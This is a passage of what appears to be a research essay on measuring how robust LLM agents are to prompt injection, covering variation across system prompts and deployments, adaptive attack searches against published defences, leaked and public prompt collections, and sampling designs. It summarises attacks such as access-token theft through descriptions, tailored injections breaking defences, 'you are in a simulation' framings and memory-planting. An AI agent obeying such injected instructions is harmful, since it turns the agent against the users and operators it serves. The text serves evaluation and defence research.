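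The paraphrase test is weaker evidence of stability than its 40 consistent results might suggest. It used one workflow and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each paraphrase only once. Ten failures out of ten are still compatible with a success rate of up to 28%. The test also reworded only the attack, not the agent's own instructions, so it doesn't show whether a different system prompt would change the outcome.

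Results differed by platform even when the agent and the attacker's goal stayed the same. An attempt to steal an access token through the description failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from trusted instructions, but they did not confirm this. They also had to adapt the scenarios to each platform, so other details changed too.

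They then rebuilt their attacks inside AgentDojo and InjecAgent to check whether simulated environments predict what happens in real ones. Of 69 combinations of attack, model and user task, 14 succeeded in live runs. The AgentDojo version predicted failure for 10 of those 14 and success for 8 of the 55 that failed. The InjecAgent version predicted failure for all 14. Often the model obeyed the attacker in the simulation, but the attack failed because the simulated machine had no stored credential to steal. Conversely, an attack succeeded in simulation because nothing there blocked outgoing connections. Neither benchmark was designed to imitate GitHub's systems, which most of the missed attacks depended on, but anyone deploying an agent on GitHub would need to know about those attacks.

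*LongPIBench* reports that attacks also kept working across different document formatting styles. But in the standard layout, every attack on paper reviews and résumés succeeded against its default model, so no other layout could have raised the rate on those tasks. That makes the result weak evidence that layout wouldn't matter for a model that resists most attacks. Attacks worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front, especially in email and code review.

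### Tests that change only the prompt

Nearly all of these comparisons change several things at once. A new scenario or dataset comes with a different instruction, user request and data, and often different tools. The comparisons show that results vary between deployment contexts, but not how much of that variation comes from the system prompt, the few-shot format or the task framing.

Few injection experiments isolate the effect of the target application's system prompt or few-shot examples. In their side experiment, Liu and colleagues found little effect, but they varied only the number of few-shot examples, not their choice, order or layout. They also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. InjecAgent's two system prompts differed in too many ways to show which change mattered.

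Cui and colleagues' test of the extra instruction comes closest to a clean experiment, because the application, the injected task and the attack stayed the same. The instruction's effect depended on both the model and the rest of the prompt. It lowered the overall attack success rate by about a fifth on Llama 3, from 29.9% to 24.3%, and by two thirds on GPT-4o-mini, from 19.3% to 6.3%. On Llama 3, it removed 45% of successful attacks in the seven laboratory tasks but 16% with real system prompts, so the laboratory results alone would have suggested nearly three times the reduction seen with real prompts.

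That instruction was about security, unlike most of what developers write in a system prompt. None of these experiments tested one agent, with fixed tools, tasks and attacks, under a range of ordinary prompts that differ in tone, length, role or company policy, so the size of *τ* for system prompts alone is unknown. The rough estimates of 6 and 17 points from the chatbot prompts include differences in the chatbots' purposes, so they could be too high for companies that build similar agents. They could also be too low for agents with tools, where a system prompt may determine whether the agent acts on a request or asks the user first.

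## Should a robustness claim concern the average deployment, the worst one, or an attacker who adapts?

Even a precise estimate of *τ*, the spread in attack success rates between contexts, would hold only for the attacks used to measure it. Psychologists who sample words or faces don't have this problem, because words and faces don't adapt to the experiment. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare designing secure protocols to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with Murphy's computer, on which a program has to survive only random errors.

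Prompt injection tests involve both deployments and attacks. Developers choose system prompts, few-shot formats and task framings for their own purposes, rarely to help an attacker. Someone with enough access could list the deployments, count their users and draw a random sample, so the average over deployments is a real quantity they could estimate. No such list exists for attacks, because attackers drop the ones that fail and repeat the ones that work.

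AgentDojo compared four attack phrasings on GPT-4o. Their average success rate was at most 17%, although one worked about half the time. Adding six phrasings that never work would bring the average below 7% without making anyone safer, since an attacker would still use the best one. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write that a fixed set of attacks measures robustness to a "frozen distribution", which an adaptive attacker does not stick to. An average over attacks logged in real traffic would be more informative, but it would go out of date as soon as attackers found something better.

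### Two systems with the same average

Suppose for now that the set of attacks is fixed, so each deployment has a single attack success rate. System A has a rate of 2% in all 100 of its deployments. System B has a rate of 40% in five deployments and 0% in the other 95. The table lists five things a claim about either system could refer to.

| Target of the claim | Definition | System A | System B |
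|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over contexts | Every deployment counts equally | 2% | 2% |
| Weighted mean | Each deployment counts in proportion to its use, or to the harm an attack could do there | 2% | 0% to 40%, depending on the weights |
| Share above a limit | Percentage of deployments with a rate over, say, 10% | 0% | 5% |
| High percentile | The rate that 99% of deployments do not exceed | 2% | 40% |
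| Worst context | The highest rate in any deployment | 2% | 40% |

Weighting by share of requests can change the mean a great deal. If B's weak five handle half of all users' requests, its weighted mean is 20%, and if they handle 1%, it is 0.4%. A plain average also counts all successful attacks as equally bad, though the five attacker tasks that CAISI repeated ranged from sending an innocuous email to downloading and running a malicious script.

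Results based on limits and percentiles also depend on the cutoff chosen. With a limit of 1% instead of 10%, all of A's deployments fail but only 5% of B's do. B's 95th percentile is zero and its 96th is 40%. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) recommends separating severity (how bad the failures are) from coverage (how widely they occur). For B, "40%, in one deployment out of 20" is more informative than any single entry in the table.

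All of these figures concern one try per deployment. If a deployment has rate *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that *N* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the expected share of deployments breached is

1 − (the mean over deployments of (1 − *p*)^*N*).

After 25 tries in each deployment, the expected share of deployments breached is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, for A. In each of B's five weak deployments, the chance that all 25 tries fail is about three in a million, so attackers breach those five and no others, or 5% of the total. The expected shares first differ at the second try, when they are 4.0% for A and 3.2% for B.

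No system with an average of 2% does worse than A on this measure. The function (1 − *p*)^*N* is convex, so for a fixed average rate, its mean is lowest when all the rates are equal. In B, all the successes fall on the same five deployments, and further successes against a deployment that has already been breached don't add to the number breached.

An attacker who knows which five deployments are weak has a much easier time with B, because two tries against any one of them succeed at least once 64% of the time. Against A, the same attacker needs 50 tries on average to succeed, whichever deployment they choose. A customer who might be running one of the weak five should therefore prefer A, and so should a vendor who most fears a single disastrous breach. A vendor worried about how many of its customers an untargeted campaign would reach should prefer B.

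Comparisons between attacks can reverse in the same way. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Of two methods they tried on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single try had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. In their model, per-item success rates follow a beta distribution, and after many tries the share of items still unbroken is proportional to *N*^(−*α*), where *N* is the number of tries. When many items have success rates close to zero, *α* is small and extra tries achieve less.

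The rise in success rate that CAISI reported, from 57% to 80% over 25 tries, suggests such a spread. If all five tasks had started at 57%, almost all would have succeeded by then, so at least one must have remained hard. One task that never succeeds and four that always do would average 80%.

The calculation for A also assumes that the tries are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a repeated-tries figure means little unless the tries really differ. In one of its jailbreak tests, a hundred tries used identical text against a model with its randomness switched off, so they differed only through small irregularities in the computation. If an attacker sends A the same message 25 times and the model always responds the same way, the share breached stays at 2%.

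### Can attackers find the weak deployments?

The traditional assumption in security is that someone will find any weakness. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that this can't hold for everyone at once, because there are far more targets than attackers. A profit-seeking attacker has to earn more on average than an attack costs, including the cost of failures and of choosing targets. If one target in 10,000 is weak and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks, they must find visible features that are about 500 times more common among weak targets than among the others. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) had made the related argument that someone who attacks people en masse faces the combined effort of all the defenders, not the weakest link.

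This argument offers little reassurance about B. One in 20 of its deployments is weak, so an attacker who needs no more than one weak target in 20 can choose at random. Five probes of each deployment would also expose about 92% of the weak ones. If only one deployment in 10,000 were weak, the mean would be a better guide to the damage from profit-seeking attackers, provided that the weak ones didn't look different from outside. It would still be a poor guide for a company with enemies who don't care about profit. Herley also assumes that attacks requiring effort for each target are expensive, which is less true when software develops attacks automatically.

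### Attacks developed against the system

The zeros in B came from assuming a fixed set of attacks. In a real test, zero means that none of the attacks tried so far worked.

In CAISI's tests of January 2025, tailored attacks raised the success rate against the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The model was then among the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The testers developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and measured the increase on tasks they had set aside, so it can't come from tailoring the text to particular requests. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments. CAISI concluded that attackers may not need detailed information about the environment they are attacking. However, AgentDojo's environments share a system prompt, so the test doesn't cover attackers who face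 an unfamiliar one.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found a similar pattern with automated methods. Attacks optimized over a set of tasks transferred to unseen tasks and domains, and did at least as well as attacks tuned to one known task. But attacks optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that in the 2026 competition, attacks that beat more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

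In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of published defences. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and chose a method to suit each one. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to success, and used the scores to write better ones. More than 500 people also took part in a competition. Against most of the defences, attack success rates rose above 90%.

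When Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each defence, the attack success rate against two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt rose from as little as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, it rose from 2% to 96%. The detector PIGuard held up better than most, with a rate of 71%. StruQ had stopped nearly all of Cui and colleagues' fixed attacks, in both laboratory tasks and real system prompts, but it failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested. The two studies defined success differently, but a defence can evidently look stable across many contexts and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

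Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not comparable between defences, because they reused each defence's original benchmark. Two of the 12 defences were also meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. The attackers were strong, too. Against one defence, MELON, their success rate was 76% without knowledge of how it works and 95% with full knowledge. The percentages are therefore a limited guide to how often ordinary criminals would succeed. The original claims of general robustness still fail, because such a claim is false if anyone can reliably break the defence.

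A search that finds no successful attack is much harder to interpret than one that does. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On a selected subset of their scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting the attack success rate together with how many kinds of attack succeeded and how many tries the attacker had.

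*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training method for agents, is unusually explicit in claiming robustness only to attacks chosen independently of the defended model. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but the optimizer never received a useful signal, so they did not count the attack's failure as evidence for the defence.

### Goals that nobody tested

Attackers choose what they want as well as how to ask for it. Benchmarks often use goals that have nothing to do with the user's request, such as showing a phishing link in answer to a question about biology. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested goals closer to that request. For example, if the user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10, the attacker might want it to say 11.

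Each of seven models received the same three attacks per test case, all fixed in advance. Some attacks were meant to produce an incorrect answer that resembled the right one, and others a related but harmful answer. The table shows how often at least one of the three attacks succeeded on language tasks.

| Model | Usual fixed goals | Related, incorrect | Related, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
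| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks six times as resistant as Claude Opus 5 when attackers pursue the usual goals, but attacks succeed considerably more often against GPT-5.6 Sol when those goals are replaced with related ones. This change appeared without an adaptive attacker or extra tries, so searching harder for ways to achieve the usual goals would not have revealed it.

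A wrong detail in a summary is often less serious than a phishing link, so one column shouldn't simply replace another. The comparison is also less exact for agents, because Gong and colleagues counted a related goal as achieved when the model made the matching tool call, but checked the usual goals by their effect on the environment. On the language tasks, one judge model scored all three columns and agreed with human markers at least 91% of the time.

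Evaluators can cover an attacker's goals more systematically than the possible wordings of an attack, because the application limits what an attacker can gain. They can go through the tools and outputs in each context, list the actions that would do damage, including small distortions of the user's own task, and weight each action by how much damage it would do.

### Does searching for the worst case make context sampling pointless?

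A security engineer might object to sampling contexts at all, because an attacker needs only one way in. On this view, the evaluator should pick one context, attack it as hard as possible, and call the defence broken if the attack succeeds. Testing thirty more system prompts would take more work without changing the verdict.

This is right for many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. When tailored attacks succeed 96% of the time in a standard benchmark, the claim of robustness is already false, and the exact rate under other prompts matters little. But the argument depends on the attack succeeding. An intensive search that fails in one context is evidence about that context only. An evaluator who picked three of B's deployments at random would miss all five weak ones about 86% of the time, and no amount of searching in those three would reveal them.

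An evaluator who looks for the worst case must still define which deployments count, just as one who draws a random sample must. Otherwise, the worst case could be a system prompt that tells an agent to obey every incoming email. That prompt would make nearly any model easy to attack, so the test couldn't distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one.

Adaptive search estimates how badly one deployment can fail against an attacker who makes an effort, while context sampling estimates how many deployments fail that badly. Running a fixed attack in a thousand contexts gives a precise success rate, but real attackers may never use that attack. An adaptive attack is more realistic, but testing it in only one context gives no information about *τ*.

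### Adapting the attack within each sampled context

An evaluator can estimate how often an adaptive attacker succeeds across deployments by sampling contexts from the target population and running a separate attack search in each. Every search should use the same attacker model, feedback and number of tries. Otherwise, a context may look safe only because it faced a weaker attack. Each context contributes one result, such as whether the attacker succeeded within the allotted tries, and the sample size is the number of contexts.

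The order of the calculation matters. Let *p*(*a*, *c*) be the success rate of attack *a* in context *c*. An attacker who sends the same text to everyone achieves at most

the maximum over *a* of (the mean over *c* of *p*(*a*, *c*)),

whereas one who adapts to each deployment can achieve

the mean over *c* of (the maximum over *a* of *p*(*a*, *c*)).

An attacker who picks the best attack for each deployment succeeds at least as often as one who uses the same attack everywhere. Suppose there are ten deployments and ten attacks, and each attack always works in a different one of the deployments and never in the other nine. Any single attack has an average success rate of 10%, but an attacker who picks the right one each time always succeeds. Researchers testing image classifiers met this problem years ago. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) recommends "attack bundling", which means taking the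 strongest attack for each example before averaging, and warns that the usual method of averaging first can underestimate the worst-case error rate by close to 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends reporting results per example.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, come close to the combined design. They generated 100 scenarios from 249 tools in 53 domains, such as tutoring, banking and home lighting. In each scenario, the attacker wants the agent to make a particular tool call that is unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless. They chose harmless actions because a model that generally follows instructions from untrusted text may still refuse a malicious one if it recognizes the harm.

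Sixteen attacker agents, in eight teams of two, then work on each scenario. They read one another's notes, look up the best attempts so far, and share up to 320 tries. Kurakin and colleagues report the percentage of scenarios in which every try failed. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, that figure was 87% after 150 tries and 66% after 320. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Argon instead, all of the first 150 tries failed in all 100 scenarios. Such figures should therefore be reported with the attacker model and the number of tries allowed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, as defender, resisted in only 10% of scenarios after 320 tries.

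These rates shouldn't be compared with single-try rates. Even if each try had only a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker making 320 independent tries would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Few real attackers can watch a company's agent respond hundreds of times, and the tests ran with Google's additional defences outside the model switched off. The scenarios vary the tools, the user's task and the attacker's goal, but their definition doesn't include a developer's system prompt. An evaluator could add a real deployment's system prompt to each scenario without changing the rest of the method.

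The design would be more informative if evaluators ran an attack developed in other contexts before starting each new search. If the imported attack does nearly as well as the tailored one, attackers don't need access to the particular deployment, as in CAISI's tests. If it does much worse, keeping the system prompt private and limiting repeated tries may offer some protection. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a context can be breached can also save money by skipping the search wherever the imported attack succeeds. An evaluator who wants the success rate of the best attack found has to run that attack again, because the highest of several hundred noisy results is partly luck.

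Limiting the adaptive search to contexts that already look vulnerable is a riskier way to save resources. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over defences on one small model, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40 vulnerable cases from that set because running them on all 420 would have taken too many resources. Some of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases. A random sample of 40 would have taken the same resources and given an unbiased estimate for all 420.

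## How should evaluators choose system prompts, few-shot formats and task framings?

A random sample requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a complete list of deployed AI systems. The available lists each leave out different kinds of deployment. An evaluator should therefore decide which deployments the result has to apply to before looking for prompts, so that the population isn't defined by whichever prompts are easiest to find.

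### Naming the target population

The target population is the set of deployment contexts that a robustness claim covers. A usable definition would be "English-language agents that run on this model, read text from outside the company deploying them, and can take at least one action that costs money or discloses private data." Two people looking at the same system would usually agree on whether it fits that definition. "Agents built on this model" is too vague, because it covers both a homework helper and an agent that can run commands on a company's servers.

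The definition also determines whether to count contexts in which an attack can't work. Suppose the attacker wants a bank transfer, and a fifth of the agents have no payment tool. If attacks succeed 10% of the time against the others, the success rate is 8% for all agents and 10% for agents that can make payments. Which rate to report depends on whether the definition includes agents without a payment tool.

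Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their results give some idea of what a realistic population contains. About 52% of the agents mainly served a company's own employees, 40% served outside customers, and the rest served other software. Just over half had a system prompt of under 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words. AgentDojo's prompt of a few lines is therefore not unusually short, but it doesn't represent the prompts of more than 10,000 tokens that some of these agents had. In the interviews, the long prompts typically belonged to agents that served outside clients and needed many restrictions.

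Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through events and professional networks, and closed the survey in October 2025. They present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. An evaluator can use the results to check that a sample isn't missing something common, but shouldn't treat the percentages as exact weights.

### Where can the prompts come from?

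The sampling frame is the actual list or source from which the evaluator draws. The table compares seven.

| Sampling frame | What it covers well | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's own production prompts | Every context behind a claim about that operator's products | Everyone else's products |
| Prompts that developers publish | Authentic text with reliable dates | Most vendors, and often the tool instructions |
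| Prompts in public code | Many small applications in many industries | Closed-source products and most agents |
| User-made chatbots | A wide range of purposes and personas | Business systems with their own tools |
| Leaked collections | Large commercial products, including tool instructions | Ordinary companies' agents; nobody can fully verify the text |
| Commissioned authors | Industries and tools that the other frames lack | Real practice, where authors have to guess at it |
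| Model-written variants | Any combination, at little cost | Real variety, since variants resemble their source |

An operator's own prompts are the best sampling frame for a claim about that operator, because the list can be complete. A company with 40 assistants can test all of them or a random sample. A model developer could do the same with its customers' prompts if the contracts allowed it. Outside researchers have to use the other frames.

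Published system prompts can differ greatly from leaked ones. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, taken from four community collections. For five Claude models, the collections held both Anthropic's published prompt and a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy made up about 35% of the published text but 9% of the leaked text, while tool instructions made up 17% of the published text and 57% of the leaked text. An agent running on the published prompt would lack most of its tool instructions, and safety rules would take up a much larger share of its prompt than in the product.

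The comparison also partly checks the leaks. For four of the five models, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the published version's five-word sequences, so those leaks are at least partly genuine. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%. The other 17,000 or so words have no official version, and no other vendor in the collections had a similar public archive.

Leaked collections also lean heavily towards a few big companies. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files, and the average file is about 4,100 words long, roughly ten times the length of a typical prompt in the survey by Pan and colleagues. A sample drawn from these files suits claims about flagship commercial products but would be a poor guide to the agents that a bank or a retailer builds for its own staff.

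Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, did more to check authenticity. They examined leaked or disclosed prompts from 88 commercial products, asked the maintainers of the collections how they had gathered them, and compared copies of the same prompt from different collections. Agreement between copies is some evidence that a prompt is authentic, though two collections can repeat the same faulty leak. Lin and colleagues also found that the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 by the end of 2025, so a set of prompts like this can be out of date within a year.

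Public code is a much larger source of prompts. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, extracted 57,640 distinct prompts from code on GitHub, covering 77 subject areas. They searched only for Python code that called a model in one of two common ways, could not reach closed-source projects, and excluded prompts for agents. The lack of agent prompts is the most serious limitation for injection tests, but the collection would still be a good sampling frame for simpler applications that summarize, classify or answer questions about untrusted text.

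Drawing prompts at random from public code can also produce a narrow sample. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) examined 92 repositories that store prompts. Six of them, all general collections rather than applications, held 88.8% of the prompts, and almost a quarter of the 92 contained duplicates. Evaluators can avoid sampling mostly from those six by drawing repositories first and then one prompt from each. For coding agents, the instruction files in software projects are another possible source, but *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier work that found such files in only 5% of the repositories sampled.

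Filtering a set of prompts can change the population it represents as much as the choice of sampling frame does. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts of user-made chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store and from HuggingChat, a similar service. From the GPT Store, they kept only chatbots that expected no uploaded files and had no custom connections to outside services. They then removed very long prompts, partial duplicates, non-English and obscene prompts, and prompts without a rule a grader could check. This left 1,850 prompts for training models and 14 for testing them.

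These filters suited a test of how well models follow the system prompt. In a test of indirect injection, though, the first two would remove exactly the chatbots that outsiders' text can reach through a file or an outside service. Mu and colleagues also edited the 14 test prompts for clarity and added a rule to each telling the model to stay on task. Cui and colleagues found that attacks rarely worked on applications with a narrow task, so this rule might lower the attack success rate. Evaluators should report every filter and edit, and how many prompts each one affected.

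Evaluators can fill the gaps by commissioning authors, as Landy and colleagues did with their fifteen teams. An evaluator might hire people who build hospital or insurance agents and give each one a job description, a set of tools and a company policy. The authors shouldn't see one another's prompts or know which defence is being tested.

### Dividing the frame and drawing from it

A simple random draw can miss an important kind of deployment. To prevent this, the evaluator can divide the frame into strata, which are groups that share some feature, and draw from each one separately. Industry, prompt length, tool access and the presence of security instructions are good features to start with.

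Patsakis and colleagues searched a subset of prompts covering all 62 vendors for five kinds of defensive instruction and found at least one in the prompts of 35 vendors. By their counts, 20 of those 35 only told the model to keep its instructions secret, which doesn't tell it how to treat commands in an email or a web page. The other 15 had at least one other kind of defensive instruction. The keyword search probably missed some instructions, but a benchmark in which every prompt warns about untrusted text would still represent a minority of these vendors.

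Length can matter because long prompts tend to contain more rules. Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, then sent messages that should trigger them. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules approached 20. The real prompts in their study had 5.1 rules on average. The exact numbers may differ for models released since early 2025 or for models under attack, which the study didn't test. But an instruction to ignore commands in documents may work well on its own and less well among 19 others, so it makes sense to test it both ways.

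Lin and colleagues note that some commercial prompts, especially for autonomous agents and coding assistants, tell the model to carry out its plan without first asking the user to confirm. This feature is also worth recording, because whether an agent asks first could easily affect attack success more than whether it works for a bank or a travel company.

The number of strata grows quickly with each added feature. Five industries, three lengths, three levels of tool access and two kinds of security instruction make 90 groups, many of them empty. Stratifying on only the two or three features most likely to affect the result, and relying on random selection to vary the rest, is usually better.

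If the sample doesn't have the same proportions as the population, the average needs weights. With *W*ₕ as stratum *h*'s share of the target population and *p̄*ₕ as the average attack success rate in the contexts drawn from it, the estimate for the population is

*μ̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *p̄*ₕ.

Suppose a quarter of deployments have relevant security instructions, and attacks succeed 2% of the time in those and 10% in the others. The population average is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%. An evaluator who tested equal numbers of each and didn't weight the results would report 6%. When the shares are unknown, as in most outside evaluations, it is more honest to report each group's rate separately or show how the average changes under different assumed shares.

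The evaluator should draw the prompts with a recorded random seed before running any attacks, after removing near-copies. Patsakis and colleagues found that 54% of the five-word sequences in the prompt of RooCode, a coding agent, also appear in the prompt of Cline, the open-source agent that RooCode's developers started from. Half of the sequences in a Tencent agent's prompt also appear in Cline's. Counting these three prompts as independent would exaggerate the sample's variety, so it is safer to draw only one prompt from each family of related prompts.

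### Few-shot formats

Worked examples were standard in research on GPT-3, but they seem to be fairly rare in current applications. Basmov and colleagues used a language model to label the prompting techniques in their collection. Examples of the desired output made up 3.3% of the labels, compared with over 45% for giving the model a role. A prompt can have several labels, so the share of prompts with examples may be higher. Among the prompts stored as a series of messages, 64% had two messages, nearly always a system prompt and a user message. Prompts with that structure can't include examples as earlier conversation turns.

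When a prompt contains examples, their layout may matter. Mu and colleagues filled conversations with 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task to see whether models would stray from their system prompts. Demonstrations spread over several turns generally distracted the models more than demonstrations in one message, and only the spread-out ones became more distracting as their number grew. This doesn't show that a developer's own examples make an agent easier to attack, since those support the task instead of disrupting it, but it suggests recording whether examples appear as separate turns or as one block of text.

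The easiest way to get a realistic mix is to keep the few-shot examples that come with each sampled prompt and add none to prompts that lack them. Combining every system prompt with every few-shot format would produce contexts that no developer would build, such as a refund agent whose examples are about code review. If the target population includes many agents with examples, evaluators can treat those agents as a separate stratum. They can then run each agent in it with its examples removed, reordered or laid out differently to isolate the effect of the format.

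### Task framings

Test scenarios often let an agent act freely, but many deployed agents are more restricted. In 16 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, the agent followed a workflow its developers had set in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Some teams let the agent only read data, and others required a person to approve critical actions. The step limits may have loosened since 2025, but a sample should still include agents under different degrees of supervision.

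Supervision also affects what counts as a successful attack. If a clerk must approve every payment, an injection that makes the agent propose a fraudulent payment hasn't yet moved any money. The evaluator can count either proposals or completed payments, but needs to use the same rule in every context. Counting completed payments also requires an assumption about how often clerks notice the fraud.

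Some features of deployments tend to occur together. Agents that serve outside customers had longer prompts and particularly restricted workflows. A public-facing agent with a two-line prompt and unrestricted access to payments may exist and would make a useful stress test, but it should count less than a common arrangement. Evaluators can avoid unlikely combinations by sampling whole deployments, keeping each one's prompt, tools and some typical requests together. This is only partly possible with leaked prompts, because a prompt may describe a tool that was never switched on in the product.

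An obviously artificial scenario could lower or raise the attack success rate. A model that treats the situation as a test may be unusually careful, or it may obey a command in a fake inbox because nothing seems to be at stake. The evidence so far is indirect. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, attacks claiming that the agent was inside a simulation worked in many scenarios, and the realistic coding scenarios had the lowest success rate. Both results fit the idea that realism makes models more careful, but the coding scenarios also differed in their tools and tasks.

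A paired test would show more clearly whether signs of artificiality affect the results. The evaluator takes a sampled context and changes only those signs, such as placeholder names, an inbox with four emails or a date years in the past, then runs the same attacks on both versions. AgentDojo's fictional company and InjecAgent's fixed date in February 2022 would be easy to replace. If the attack success rates differ, the realistic version is the better guide to deployment.

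### Does each context still test the same thing?

A context can produce a low attack success rate for reasons unrelated to resistance, so an injection test has to keep the definition of success and the attack effort the same across contexts, and the attacker's text has to reach the model in every one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires different versions of a test prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. This suits estimating the noise in a single measurement, but it is too strict for a sample of deployments, which differ in their tasks and answer formats.

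Most problems show up in a few runs without an attack. The evaluator can give the agent its ordinary task and check that it finishes the job and reads the place where the attacker's text will go. The evaluator can then ask, as the user, for the action that the attacker wants. If the agent has no tool for that action, the attack would fail however robust the model is. The evaluator can also run the success check on ordinary output, because the check may count normal behaviour as a successful attack, as with GPT-4o's ordinary approvals of code changes in LongPIBench.

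Some contexts will fail these checks, and the evaluator needs a rule for handling them before seeing any attack results. The evaluator could repair them, replace each with another draw from the same stratum, or keep them with a rate of zero if deployments in the target population also lack the missing tool. Without a rule, the evaluator can too easily find a reason to drop contexts that give unwelcome results.

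Shortening a long prompt to save money also needs checking. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant text in an agent's memory, reconstructed Claude's system prompt from leaks. It came to 252,127 characters, so most runs used a shorter version without the sections on unrelated tools. The measured rate was 32 out of 50 with the full prompt and 31 out of 50 with the short one, but the standard error of the difference is almost 10 percentage points. The true rate with the full prompt could be anywhere from 17 points lower to 21 points higher than with the short one, so the comparison rules out only a very large effect.

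For each context, evaluators should also record the software that runs the agent. Messing treats changing this software as changing the prompt, because the software sets the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the agent acts.

### Why 100 paraphrases are not 100 contexts

Asking a language model to reword one system prompt 100 times is the cheapest way to get what looks like a large sample. Let *β*² be the variance in attack success rates between the original prompts of different deployments, and *ω*² the variance between paraphrases of the same prompt. With one original and *m* paraphrases, the variance of the average, leaving out trial noise, is

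*β*² + *ω*²/*m*.

More paraphrases shrink only the second term. The number of independently chosen prompts that would give the same precision is

(*β*² + *ω*²) / (*β*² + *ω*²/*m*).

Suppose *β* is 6 percentage points, the rough estimate for real chatbot prompts on GPT-5-mini, and *ω* is 1 point. Then 100 paraphrases are equivalent to 37 / 36.01, or about 1.03, independent prompts. Even if rewording a prompt changed the rate as much as moving to a different deployment, the 100 paraphrases would be equivalent to only about two independent prompts.

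The paraphrases also make the result look much more certain than it is. Their standard deviation is 1 point, so an analyst who treats them as 100 contexts gets a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% range of ±0.2 points. But the original prompt's score could easily be 6 points from the population average, and the analyst couldn't tell from the data.

In Messing's analyses, *ω* was small. Rewording the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. Nobody has shown that rewording matters as little when an attacker is involved, but the calculation hardly depends on whether it does.

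Prompts with different wording can also describe similar deployments. Patsakis and colleagues compared leaked prompts by shared five-word sequences and by similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. The prompts for two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 for meaning but only 0.014 for shared text. Software that looks for copied text would keep both in the sample. They may both belong there because they are separate products, but an evaluator who included 20 such pairs would learn a lot about coding agents and little about anything else.

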